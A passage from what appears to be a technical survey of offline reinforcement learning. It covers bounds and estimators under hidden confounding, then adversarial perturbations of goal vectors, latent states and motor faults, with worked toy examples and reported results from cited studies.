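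for every state $k$, so that the visits flowing into a state match the visits to it. Many ratios qualify because $b(a \mid s,u)$ is known only within limits. The smallest and largest average rewards among them are the bounds. Checking one candidate is easy, but finding the extremes is a hard optimisation problem, and the demonstration was a small grid world.

Kallus and Zhou's assumption generally fails when a hidden trait stays fixed for each person and affects where they go, although their paper says it also covers fixed traits. If one type of user tries the door more often, the records of the room behind it contain too many users of that type, whereas a policy that can't see types would send both types there equally often. The ratio then depends on the hidden trait, which the assumption doesn't allow. Hidden variables that last a whole episode are therefore harder to handle than ones that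 change at every step.

### When only one decision is confounded

Namkoong and colleagues propose a different restriction. In many settings, an expert makes one early decision using unrecorded information, and staff then follow standard protocols based on recorded measurements. In their example of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, an undiagnosed heart condition may affect whether a doctor starts antibiotics on arrival, but it has less influence on later decisions.

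Their $\Gamma$ compares the odds of an action under two values of the hidden variable, rather than under one value and on average. The door therefore has $\Gamma = 4/(1/4) = 16$ on their scale. The method estimates the outcome with an expectile whose parameter is $1/(1+\Gamma)$. This low expectile guards against unfavorable explanations of the data, whereas implicit Q-learning uses a high one to find good actions. For the door, the expectile solves $0.8(1-m) = 16 \times 0.2\,m$, which gives $m = 0.2$. This equals the fraction of days the door was unlocked among those when nobody tried it. Averaging it with the 0.8 from the other half of the days gives the true value of 0.5.

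In a sepsis simulator, Namkoong and colleagues compared a policy that always gives antibiotics at first with a worse one that never does. They generated data with $\Gamma = 5$ and increased the assumed $\Gamma$ until the two policies' bounds overlapped. This happened at 5.6 with their method and at 1.75 with a cruder bound that multiplies or divides every outcome by $\Gamma$. Their method could confirm the right choice despite strong confounding, provided that the confounding affected only one known decision. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reports that the bounds stop being informative at a $\Gamma$ of about 1.5 if every decision may be confounded.

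### Penalising disagreement between possible worlds

*Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding* (2023) builds several models with different hidden variables, all of which reproduce the records, and measures how much they disagree, rather than setting a limit in advance.

The door's records are consistent with many models. If there is no hidden variable, the door works 80% of the time. If it was always unlocked on the days when nobody tried it, it works 90% of the time. In the true model, it works 50% of the time. The door's average value across these three models is 0.73, slightly above that of the sure route. Subtracting the standard deviation of 0.17 lowers this to 0.56, so the learner takes the sure route, which has the same value in every model.

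An ordinary ensemble measures uncertainty that shrinks as data accumulate, whereas Delphic uncertainty remains even with unlimited data. But the penalty depends on which worlds the training process finds. If every model happened to leave out the hidden variable, they would all give 0.8 and the penalty would vanish. Hess and colleagues describe the approach as a heuristic without theoretical guarantees. It improved on standard methods in simulated and real-world tests, all based on medical scenarios. Modelling many compatible worlds may require a lot of computation for large problems.

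### Sharper bounds for one decision

Hess and colleagues give a better way to estimate the sharp bound from limited data and to train a policy on it. Their method covers a single decision with any finite number of treatments. An earlier minimax method by Kallus and Zhou sorts all records by estimated effect to find one threshold that separates high weights from low ones. A small error in one estimated probability can move the threshold and change the weights of the whole dataset. Hess and colleagues calculate the worst case directly and correct the leading error from estimating the quantities it depends on.

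The table shows the average improvement over random treatment in their simulations, where higher is better. Both robust methods received the correct $\Gamma$.

| Method | $\Gamma=2$ | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard doubly robust method | 1.30 | 0.71 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Earlier minimax method | 1.21 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| Hess and colleagues | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.30 |

When confounding was weak, ignoring it worked best. The new method was clearly better from $\Gamma = 4$, although its results at $\Gamma = 16$ varied widely. When the true $\Gamma$ was 7, the new method still beat the standard method even if it assumed a value of 100. The minimax method handles overestimates of $\Gamma$ less well because it optimises the guaranteed improvement over a baseline policy, and returns to that baseline when the assumed $\Gamma$ is large.

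Hess and colleagues also used a randomised trial of aspirin and heparin for stroke, in which the true effects are known. They created confounding by removing 60% of the untreated patients with above-average blood pressure and 60% of the aspirin patients with below-average blood pressure, then deleting the blood pressure column. Their method found the best treatment policy and performed best at $\Gamma = 24$. An analyst without the trial's results could not have picked that value, but only very small values did badly. On a second dataset, about home visits to infants, their method improved on random treatment by 3.05 at $\Gamma = 1.6$, compared with 2.19 for the standard method. The improvement was already 2.42 at $\Gamma = 1$, where the method allows for no confounding, so part of its gain over the standard method must come from something other than accounting for confounding.

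The theorem guarantees that, with high probability, a policy does little worse than its estimated bound, but not that the policy is the best one in the real world. For outcomes between $-1$ and 1, $\Gamma = 4$ and 95% confidence, the sampling error in the guarantee falls below 0.1 only after about 500,000 records. For large $\Gamma$, the number of records needed grows with $\Gamma^2$.

### Causal Bellman bounds

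A learner can avoid choosing $\Gamma$ by assuming nothing about the hidden variable's influence on actions. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use the lower bound

$$\underline{Q}(s,a) = b(a \mid s)\,\mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} \underline{Q}(s',a') \,\big|\, s,a\right] + \left(1-b(a \mid s)\right)\left(r_{\min} + \gamma \min_{s'} \max_{a'} \underline{Q}(s',a')\right).$$

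When the demonstrator took action $a$, the causal bound uses the recorded outcome. When the demonstrator did something else, the bound uses the lowest possible reward, $r_{\min}$, and the worst possible next state. This resembles the robust Bellman equation with an unlimited $\Gamma$, except that the sensitivity model uses the worst outcome recorded for that action, while the causal bound uses the worst outcome possible anywhere. The table shows how much this difference matters for single decisions.

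| Choice | True value | Naive estimate | Sensitivity model, very large $\Gamma$ | Causal bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door, unlocked on half the days | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Sure route | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.35 |
| Right-hand exit from the first section | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |

The sensitivity model fails for the right-hand exit. The regulars turned right only when that exit was open, so their probabilities of turning right were 0 and 1, which no finite $\Gamma$ allows. The records also contain no failures for the adversary to weight more heavily. The causal bound is correct there, but it undervalues the sure route because users took that route only half the time. A learner that maximises the causal bound would choose the door, with a bound of 0.4, over the sure route, with a bound of 0.35, and would lose 0.2 per day, as the naive learner does. The bound is valid for each action, but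 comparing bounds favours actions that demonstrators took often.

Li and colleagues built this bound into the deep Q-network (DQN), a standard algorithm for Atari games, and tested it on 12 games. The demonstrator saw the whole screen, but part of it was hidden from the learner. In Pong, the demonstrator tends to aim at the centre only when the opponent is stuck in a corner, so centre shots look better than they are when the opponent is hidden. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the demonstrator scores 1, the version with the bound averaged 1.04 and the three ordinary versions averaged between 0.09 and 0.13. The version with the bound beat the demonstrator in seven games. It won at Pong by 21 points, while the ordinary versions lost by more than 20.

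The experiment does not isolate the effect of confounding. The causal update gives a low target to every action the demonstrator did not take, as conservative offline methods do, whereas the baselines were all versions of DQN that lack this feature. Some of the gain may therefore come from avoiding extrapolation error and staying close to a strong demonstrator. The learner also never acted itself, but it requested new demonstrations throughout a million training steps instead of learning from a fixed dataset.

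### Biased records as a guide to later learning

A learner that will eventually act can use the bounds to decide which options to test. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how to combine confounded records with an online learner that tries the options with the highest plausible value. With no assumption about the users' knowledge, the door's value lies between 0.4 and 0.9. The learner should test the door if the alternative has a guaranteed value of 0.7, but could skip it if another route had a guaranteed value of 0.95.

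Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data*, use an upper bound to do *reward shaping*, which adds $\phi(s') - \phi(s)$ to the reward for each move. The *potential* $\phi$ should be high in promising states. Their way of adding it leaves the optimal policies unchanged, though a poor potential can slow learning.

Li and colleagues give the example of a walking robot that can be stable or unstable. The true values are 5.5 when stable and 5.0 when unstable. Ordinary value learning gives 10 for both states from a competent demonstrator's records. From an incompetent demonstrator's records, it gives $-42$ when stable and $-23$ when unstable, so shaping with these values would discourage stability. Li and colleagues instead set $\phi$ to an optimistic counterpart of the causal bound, calculated by assuming the best possible result whenever the demonstrator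 chose another action.

With several datasets, they take the lowest upper bound for each state. This can tighten the bound a lot when demonstrators differ. In the door example, the users' records give an upper bound of 0.9, but records from newcomers who always try the door would give 0.5, the true value.

Juliani and colleagues extended reward shaping to continuous control, where the probability of any exact action is zero and a search over all states is impossible. They fit Gaussian distributions to the demonstrator's actions and to the changes in state, and look for the best nearby state instead of the best state anywhere. They also replace the maximum over actions with an average over the demonstrator's actions. The result may not be an upper bound, but this matters less for shaping than it would for a safety guarantee. Without shaping, a simulated hopping robot that could not observe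 its thigh joint angle reached less than half the performance of one with complete observations. Across the test environments, shaping with the approximate bound did better than both no shaping and shaping with ordinary offline value estimates.

### Where does Γ come from?

The most serious objection to sensitivity models is that the data cannot determine $\Gamma$. The door's records would look the same if users had no hidden knowledge and the door worked 80% of the time. *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration* acknowledges this. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) has policymakers choose $\Gamma$ based on their prior beliefs, and Namkoong and colleagues suggest consulting the doctors who made the decisions.

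An analyst can make the question easier by finding the smallest $\Gamma$ that would change the decision, which is 2 for the door with the sharp bound. The expert then only has to judge whether hidden knowledge could double the odds of trying the door, for example by raising the probability from 0.5 to 0.67.

Another approach is to calibrate $\Gamma$ against recorded variables by leaving one out, re-estimating the probabilities of treatment, and measuring how far the odds move. *Doubly valid and doubly sharp sensitivity analysis to unobserved confounding* (2026) does this for a medical dataset on right heart catheterisation, a procedure for monitoring critically ill patients. The estimates range from 1.07 for a history of immunosuppression to 35.6 for a measure of how well the lungs supply the blood with oxygen. Most variables gave values above the level at which the conclusion would fail,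 so the analysis could not establish that the procedure reduces survival at 30 days. Calibration exposed a fragile result here, but it does not determine a single $\Gamma$. The door's sharp bound would be 0.79 at $\Gamma = 1.07$ and 0.41 at $\Gamma = 35.6$. The missing variable could also be stronger than any of the recorded ones.

*Robust Sensitivity Analysis via Augmented Percentile Bootstrap* (2025) lets the strength of confounding vary instead of using one limit for everybody. Under a single limit, a few people with strong private information force $\Gamma$ up for the whole population, which makes the bounds too wide. The method also allows some people's true probabilities to be 0 or 1, as the regulars' were.

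### Using extra information to find the true value

Some datasets contain a *proxy*, a recorded variable that reflects the hidden one imperfectly. Suppose the lights behind the door are on during 90% of unlocked days and 20% of locked days. If they are on during 55% of all days, the share $p$ of unlocked days satisfies $0.9p + 0.2(1-p) = 0.55$, so $p = 0.5$, which gives the learner the door's true value.

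The learner usually doesn't know the rates of 90% and 20%. *Proximal* methods replace them with a second proxy. With $W$ as the lights and $Z$ as the second proxy, such as the number of cars outside, they look for a *bridge function* $h$ that satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r - h(W,a) \mid Z, a\right] = 0$$

on the days when users took action $a$. The average of $h(W,a)$ over all days is then the value of imposing $a$. For the door, $h$ is 1.14 when the lights are on and $-0.29$ when they are off, so the average is $0.55 \times 1.14 - 0.45 \times 0.29 = 0.5$. This works only if each proxy is informative about the lock and related to the other proxy and to the result in the right ways. If the number of cars affected the lights directly, for example, the answer could be wrong, and the records may not reveal it.

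Venkatesh and Malikopoulos use this approach to recover the reward in a contextual MDP whose context influenced the demonstrator. da Costa Cunha and colleagues report that PACE, their proxy-based method, earned 65% more reward under confounding in test environments they designed.

An instrument can also help if it changes the action but affects the outcome only through that action. If a building manager sent reminders to use the door on random days, and everyone obeyed, half the attempts on those days would succeed. If only some people obeyed, the learner would need further assumptions to find the exact value.

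A single dataset may lack the right proxies or instruments, or may come from a different setting than the one where the policy will be used. In *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, Liao, Ren and Yang combine several datasets to learn a policy for a target setting. For example, one hospital's records might include an instrument, another's might include proxies, and the target hospital might have a different mix of patients. The method uses a causal diagram to mark which parts of the process may differ between hospitals, and takes each part from a source where it matches the target. It then estimates the bridge functions and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value across all estimates that the data support.

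For single decisions with linear models, the policy's shortfall shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of records, so halving it takes four times as much data. The result for several decisions also assumes Gaussian dynamics. Both results assume the causal diagram is correct. If the diagram wrongly marks two hospitals as alike in some respect, collecting more records will not remove the resulting bias.

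## Adversarial perturbation of goals and latent vectors

The adversary in the last section could change only the explanation of the records. Another kind leaves the records unchanged and alters the goal vector $z$ that a policy $\pi(a \mid s,z)$ receives at deployment. The largest loss it can cause measures how unstable the policy is. Calculating this loss is useful even if nobody intends harm, because an accidental error can't do more damage than the worst error of the same size.

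Suppose the true goal is $z$ but the policy receives $z+\delta$. Write $J_z(\pi, z+\delta)$ for the policy's expected return, scored by the reward for the true goal. Adversarial training looks for

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_z\left[\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon} J_z(\pi, z+\delta)\right],$$

where $\epsilon$ limits the length of the disturbance. Training with random noise would replace the minimum with an average over $\delta$. Ordinary training for many goals sets $\delta$ to zero and averages only over $z$, much as domain randomisation averages over hidden dynamics.

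Errors in $z$ can arise without an attacker. When $z$ comes from a least-squares fit of state features to rewards, as in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026), errors in the rewards carry over to $z$. Suppose two states have features $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ and true rewards of 0.8 and 0.6, so that $z = (0.8, 0.6)$. If the user records both rewards as 0.7, $z$ becomes $(0.7, 0.7)$.

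### How large a disturbance changes the action

That error is just large enough to matter for a policy that uses the forward-backward rule to choose between two actions, taking the one with the higher $F(a)^\top z$. Suppose $F(a_1) = (1,0)$ and $F(a_2) = (0,1)$ are fixed. With $z = (0.8, 0.6)$, the actions have values of 0.8 and 0.6, so the first leads by 0.2. Adding a disturbance $\delta = (\delta_1, \delta_2)$ to $z$ changes this lead by $\delta_1 - \delta_2$. The shortest disturbance that removes the lead is $(-0.1, 0.1)$, with length $\sqrt{0.02} \approx 0.141$. A longer disturbance in the same direction makes the policy choose the second action, which is worth 0.2 less under the original $z$.

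In general, if $a^*$ is the policy's choice for the undisturbed $z$, no disturbance shorter than

$$\min_{b \ne a^*} \frac{(F(a^*) - F(b))^\top z}{\lVert F(a^*) - F(b)\rVert}$$

can change it. The lead alone is a poor measure of safety, because doubling every $F(a)$ doubles the lead but leaves this distance unchanged.

In a real forward-backward representation, $F$ also depends on $z$, so disturbing $z$ changes $F$ too. If the difference $F(a_1) - F(a_2)$ can change by as much as $z$ does, the guaranteed distance in the example falls from 0.141 to about 0.080.

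Random noise does much less damage than an adversarial disturbance of the same length. At length 0.2, an adversary can always change the choice, but random noise does so only a quarter of the time. If $z$ has 98 more coordinates, for which the two actions have the same $F$, the adversary still needs a length of only 0.141. Random noise of length 0.2 then succeeds less than once in a billion tries, because nearly all of it falls on coordinates that don't affect the choice. A policy can therefore pass every test with random noise and still be vulnerable to small adversarial disturbances.

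### When stability costs performance

Suppose the goals $(0.8, 0.6)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$ are equally common. The ordinary policy earns 0.8 on both without an attack, but an adversary can reduce this to 0.6 on both once $\epsilon$ exceeds 0.141. No policy can average more than 0.7 under attack at that $\epsilon$, because the adversary can change either goal to $(0.7, 0.7)$, and the policy then can't tell which goal was the original.

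When $\epsilon$ is below 0.283, a policy can average 0.7 under attack without doing worse when undisturbed. It takes the first action unless the second leads by almost 0.2, which fully protects the first goal but leaves the second exposed. At 0.283, the adversary can turn one goal vector into the other. A policy that averages 0.7 under attack then can't average more than 0.7 undisturbed, so it might as well ignore $z$. The limit $\epsilon$ should therefore be smaller than the distance between any two goals that the user needs the policy to tell apart.

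In longer tasks, the right limit also varies from state to state. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a narrow bridge. An agent on open ground can recover from badly corrupted observations, but the same corruption on the bridge makes crossing impossible. Training against too strong an adversary can produce a policy that avoids the goal, or leave the agent with no reward to learn from.

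Their remedy adjusts the strength of the attack so that a policy adapted to it can still recover a fraction $\alpha$ of the gap between the worst-case and undisturbed values. Policies trained with intermediate values of $\alpha$ withstood a wide range of attack strengths, kept their undisturbed performance, and did better than policies trained at a fixed or randomly varied strength. These agents learned by interaction, and the examples concern observations and dynamics rather than goals.

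### Attacks on goal-conditioned policies

In early work on goal-conditioned agents, the adversary acted in the agent's environment and did not alter its goal. In *Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of an Adversary*, Purves, Liò and Cangea (2022) trained agents against an opponent that could, for example, change digits the agent was trying to set. They warned that an agent trained against only the strongest opponent may overfit to it, and instead used copies of the agent's own improving policy as opponents.

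In *ReRoGCRL*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2023) attacked policies trained offline to move a simulated robot arm to a goal. The attack slightly changes the input to push the network's internal representation of the state and goal away from the correct one. It can alter either the state or the goal, but the main results come from altering only the state. On the simplest reaching task, the attack cut the return of one algorithm, DDPG, from 29.9 to 1.9, while random noise left it at 28.9. A second algorithm's return fell from 27.8 to 11.2, and that of a third, which learns by imitating relabelled experience, hardly changed.

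Their defence adds attacked examples to the training data. On the reaching task, DDPG's return under attack was 1.9 without the defence and 27.7 with it. This comparison overstates the improvement, because the undefended score comes from a stronger variant of the attack than the one described for the defended agent. Under that weaker variant, the undefended agent scored about 6. The defence made little difference to the second algorithm on most tasks.

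*Spoofing the Latent State* (Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence about goals. It describes an attack on LeWorldModel, a model trained on recorded trajectories that turns images into vectors and predicts how actions change them. To carry out a task, a planner encodes a picture of the desired outcome as a goal vector, then searches for actions whose predicted result is closest to that vector. The attack changed each pixel value in the goal picture by at most 4 or 8 out of 255, which is hard to see. It aimed to make the encoder represent an object in a different position.

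Bhosikar and colleagues also gave the planner an unaltered picture of that other outcome but still scored the planner on the original goal. The table shows success rates in per cent.

| Task | Correct goal | Altered by up to 4 | Altered by up to 8 | Honest but different goal | Random noise up to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a block | 87.0 | 32.3 | 21.3 | 18.3 | 87.7 |
| Move between two rooms | 86.0 | 38.4 | 30.0 | 38.4 | 87.2 |
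| Reach with an arm | 61.2 | 29.6 | 26.0 | 17.6 | 60.4 |
| Move a cube | 70.0 | 53.6 | 53.2 | 55.6 | 70.8 |

For pushing a block, the smaller alteration lowered success by 54.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 48.7 to 60.7). The comparison with a different goal shows that most of this drop occurred because the planner still worked but pursued the wrong outcome. With the larger alteration, the block ended nearer the false position than the true one in 65% of episodes. Random noise moved the encoded vector by at most 0.42, whereas a successful attack had to move it by 7 to 18, which fits the geometry of the linear example.

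The cube task seems more robust only because the cube started close enough to its goal in 73% of episodes. In the remaining episodes, the planner succeeded 39% of the time even with the correct picture.

LeWorldModel has a monitor that flags observations that differ from its predictions, but the monitor can't detect an altered goal because the model never predicts the goal image. Bhosikar and colleagues assumed that the attacker has the encoder's weights and can edit the digital image. They did not test a defence.

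In one of their checks, success on the arm task fell from 56% to between 27% and 30% without any attack, when they redrew the goal pictures with the same arm position but a slightly shifted floor pattern. They replaced those pictures before running the main comparison. A rendering change that is irrelevant to the goal can evidently lower success as much as a deliberate attack if the encoder has not learned to ignore it.

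A different goal representation could remove some of this sensitivity. In *Dual Goal Representations*, Park, Mann and Levine (2025) describe a goal by how long it takes to reach from every other state. They prove that this representation is the same for any two observations of the same underlying state, however different they look, and that it retains enough information for an optimal policy. Their practical method improved offline goal-reaching across 20 tasks. But the proof assumes exact travel times, and a neural network that estimates them from images may still respond to small alterations it never saw in training.

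### Recovering from states nobody recorded

An offline learner could in principle train against disturbed goals by choosing an action for $z+\delta$ and using its Q-function to estimate that action's value under the true goal $z$. In the corridor, the records contain both turns, so the learner could estimate how much worse a wrong turn is. But if a wrong turn leads to a side room that no walker entered, the records contain no way back. Any value for leaving that room by a particular door fits the data equally well, so the learner can't determine which disturbances are harmful or how to recover from them.

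Ayabe, Otomo and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations*, tested how well policies perform when their actions are perturbed. At the start of each episode, they changed the strength of each motor in a simulated robot by up to 30%, or 50% for the ant. They chose these changes either at random or by searching for those that reduced reward the most. The table gives average rewards for three offline algorithms trained on expert data and three online ones.

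| Robot | Offline: no fault / random / worst found | Online: no fault / random / worst found |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,533 / 1,624 / 376 | 3,039 / 2,036 / 426 |
| Cheetah | 10,814 / 7,756 / 595 | 7,187 / 5,997 / 4,180 |
| Ant | 4,467 / 3,090 / −1,280 | 5,641 / 4,183 / 1,427 |

The worst faults disabled both kinds of policy on the hopper, but the offline policies were much more fragile on the cheetah and the ant. The cheetah comparison is hard to interpret because the offline policies also ran faster, and a faster gait may be easier to destabilize. On the ant, the offline policies were slower even without faults, so speed does not explain the difference.

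Data from a less skilled policy gave better protection. On the cheetah, it raised the reward under the worst faults from 595 to 3,281 but lowered the reward without faults from 10,814 to 5,536. On the ant, it raised the reward under the worst faults from −1,280 to 1,711 and lowered the reward without faults from 4,467 to 3,980. Ayabe and colleagues attribute the gain to the wider range of states and actions in these datasets.

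Adding the faults to the recorded actions failed badly. With the worst-case faults, the cheetah's reward fell to 857 even when its motors worked normally. The altered records were wrong because they kept the rewards and next states of the original actions. Suppose a weak motor delivers 70% of the torque that the policy commands. To produce a recorded torque of 0.7, the policy would have to command 1.0, but the altered data would pair that torque's outcome with a command of 0.49. A learner given the fault could correct the commands, but it would still have no outcomes for states missing from the records.

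### What fine-tuning adds

If the dataset lacks the necessary experience, the agent can collect it. In *Adversarial Fine-Tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control*, Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) trained policies offline on expert data, then fine-tuned them for a million steps in simulation, adding motor faults in some episodes. They dropped the penalty that keeps the policy close to the data, because it can rule out the unusual commands needed to compensate for a fault. To save computation, they used the offline policy to search for harmful faults before fine-tuning, instead of repeating the search as the policy improved.

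The table compares scores without faults with scores under the worst faults found, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100.

| Training | Hopper | Cheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline only | 111 / 14 | 97 / 12 | 120 / −21 |
| Online only, with worst-case faults | 81 / 57 | 34 / 28 | 34 / 24 |
| Offline, then practice without faults | 89 / 17 | 93 / 41 | 128 / 33 |
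| Offline, then practice with random faults | 103 / 57 | 94 / 52 | 134 / 56 |
| Offline, then practice with worst-case faults | 84 / 84 | 90 / 55 | 130 / 92 |

Training with worst-case faults gave the best protection on all three robots. Training with random faults protected the cheetah almost as well but the other two robots much less. Offline training also helped, since policies trained on the same kind of faults without it did worse after the million steps used for fine-tuning.

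Most of the loss in undisturbed performance came from fine-tuning itself, not from the faults. The hopper lost 27 points compared with the offline policy, but it lost 23 when fine-tuned without faults, so the faults account for only about 4. The cheetah lost 7 points, about 4 of them from ordinary fine-tuning, and the ant improved.

Ayabe and colleagues also varied how often faults occurred during training. When they raised the frequency steadily for three million steps, the hopper's fault-free score was 77. When they raised it only while the policy was improving and lowered it when performance fell, the score was 98, with similar protection against faults. But the second schedule's fault-free score had been 100 after one million steps and 75 after two million, so its advantage depends partly on when training stops.

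The protection comes from experience outside the original dataset. A simulator can easily supply a million disturbed steps, but in many real settings a policy can't practice this way. The study also disturbed motors, not goals. A policy can compensate for a weak motor by commanding more torque, but if someone changes its goal vector, the policy needs other evidence of what the user wanted.

### Perturbing inferred intentions during offline training

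The closest work that stays offline is PLATO, a method for offline meta-reinforcement learning from Jeong, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Latent Task-aware Optimization for Robust Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning*. The policy in such methods normally trains only on vectors from the training tasks, so a task outside their range can produce a vector that it has never received. PLATO therefore creates such vectors during training. If $c$ is the average of a batch of inferred vectors and $d$ is the distance from $c$ to $z$, it uses

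$$z' = z + \alpha\,\sigma_d \left(\frac{d}{\bar d}\right)^2 \frac{z-c}{d},$$

where $\bar d$ and $\sigma_d$ are the mean and standard deviation of the distances, and $\alpha$ sets the overall size. The change always points away from the centre, and a vector at twice the average distance moves four times as far as one at the average distance.

Several learned models then predict short trajectories for $z'$, and the policy trains on them, with less weight on steps where the models disagree. The Q-function trains only on real transitions. Jeong and colleagues prove that adding imagined transitions can bias the Q-function in proportion to the models' error, and adding them reduced performance on all six tasks where they tried it. However, leaving them out means that the policy relies on the Q-function's estimates for vectors the Q-function never trained on.

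PLATO does not solve the min-max problem, because it treats $z'$ as a new task instead of a corrupted version of the old one. In the linear example, the policy should still take the first action if an error turns $(0.8, 0.6)$ into $(0.6, 0.8)$, but it should switch if the user has the second goal. PLATO trains the policy to switch, so it could even make the policy more sensitive to errors in $z$.

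The table compares PLATO with CSRO, the method that supplies its encoder, on tasks inside and outside the training range. Higher is better.

| Task | Inside: CSRO / PLATO | Outside: CSRO / PLATO |
|---|---|---|
| Ant, unknown direction | 547 / 617 | −17 / 139 |
| Humanoid, unknown direction | 632 / 858 | 624 / 806 |
| Walker, unknown friction | 386 / 682 | 361 / 649 |
| Walker, unknown mass | 311 / 507 | 315 / 401 |
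| Hopper, unknown friction | 584 / 526 | 358 / 369 |

PLATO had the highest average return outside the training range on all eight tasks, although its lead over the best competitor was small on four of them. On the humanoid and both walker tasks, it improved on CSRO at least as much inside the range as outside, so much of its benefit on these tasks may come from extra imagined experience rather than from practice with unfamiliar vectors. The ant task provides better evidence of extrapolation, because the improvement was 70 inside the range and 156 outside. On the hopper task with unknown friction, return got worse inside the range.

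Replacing the outward direction with a random one reduced performance on five of six tasks and improved it on the humanoid. Jeong and colleagues did not test directions chosen to lower the return.

Other studies cover parts of the problem. *Disentangling Policy from Offline Task Representation Learning via Adversarial Data Augmentation* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) trains the task encoder on examples designed to make it identify the wrong task, and reports better identification and generalisation. These examples change the encoder's input, not the vector that the policy receives. *Adversarial Robust Decision Transformer* (2024) trains offline on worst-case returns, but its adversary acts in the environment. *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR* (2026) comes closest to the min-max objective, because its adversary searches for the small change to an instruction's vectors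 that most reduces the model's expected reward. However, it uses this method on models that answer questions about images and other inputs, and that generate new answers during training.

Direct evidence is limited because no published study appears to have trained an offline policy against the worst-case small perturbation of an inferred intention and reported its returns with and without that perturbation.

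### Robustness to a different mix of tasks

*Distributionally robust* training gives the adversary another kind of power. The adversary chooses which tasks are common, and the policy receives the correct information about each one:

$$\max_\pi\; \min_{q:\, D(q, p) \le \epsilon}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}\left[J_z(\pi, z)\right].$$

Here $p$ is the distribution of training tasks and $D$ measures how far $q$ may depart from it. Suppose the policy in the corridor has no information about a visitor's goal, and 60% of past visitors wanted the left exit. If that share can't fall below 50%, always turning left is at least as good as a coin flip. If it can fall to 45%, always turning left guarantees only 0.45, while a coin flip guarantees 0.5.

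Because the size of a future shift is rarely known in advance, *Distributionally Adaptive Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2022) trains a family of policies for different values of $\epsilon$. *Robust Fast Adaptation from Adversarially Explicit Task Distribution Generation* (2024) describes two related objectives, one for the worst group of tasks and one for the average over the worst fraction of tasks.

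The measured benefits vary. *Theoretical Investigations and Practical Enhancements on Tail Task Risk Minimization* (2024) tested a simulated robot finding a destination. Its best robust method raised the average return from −21.1 to −19.2, but the return on the worst half of tasks rose only from −29.2 to −28.4, which is within the variation between runs. In *Fast and Robust* (2025), a method that deliberately samples difficult and varied tasks beat its competitors by more than 15% on the worst tenth of tasks in all but one benchmark, with average returns similar to those of ordinary training. An earlier robust method in the same comparison lost average return and gained little robustness. These agents learned by interacting with simulators, so the results don't show how well the same objectives would work with a fixed dataset.

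Even fully achieving this objective would not make a policy stable. A policy that acts optimally for every correctly stated goal already has the best possible return under any mix of tasks. The policy in the linear example does this, yet a disturbance slightly longer than 0.141 makes it choose the wrong action.
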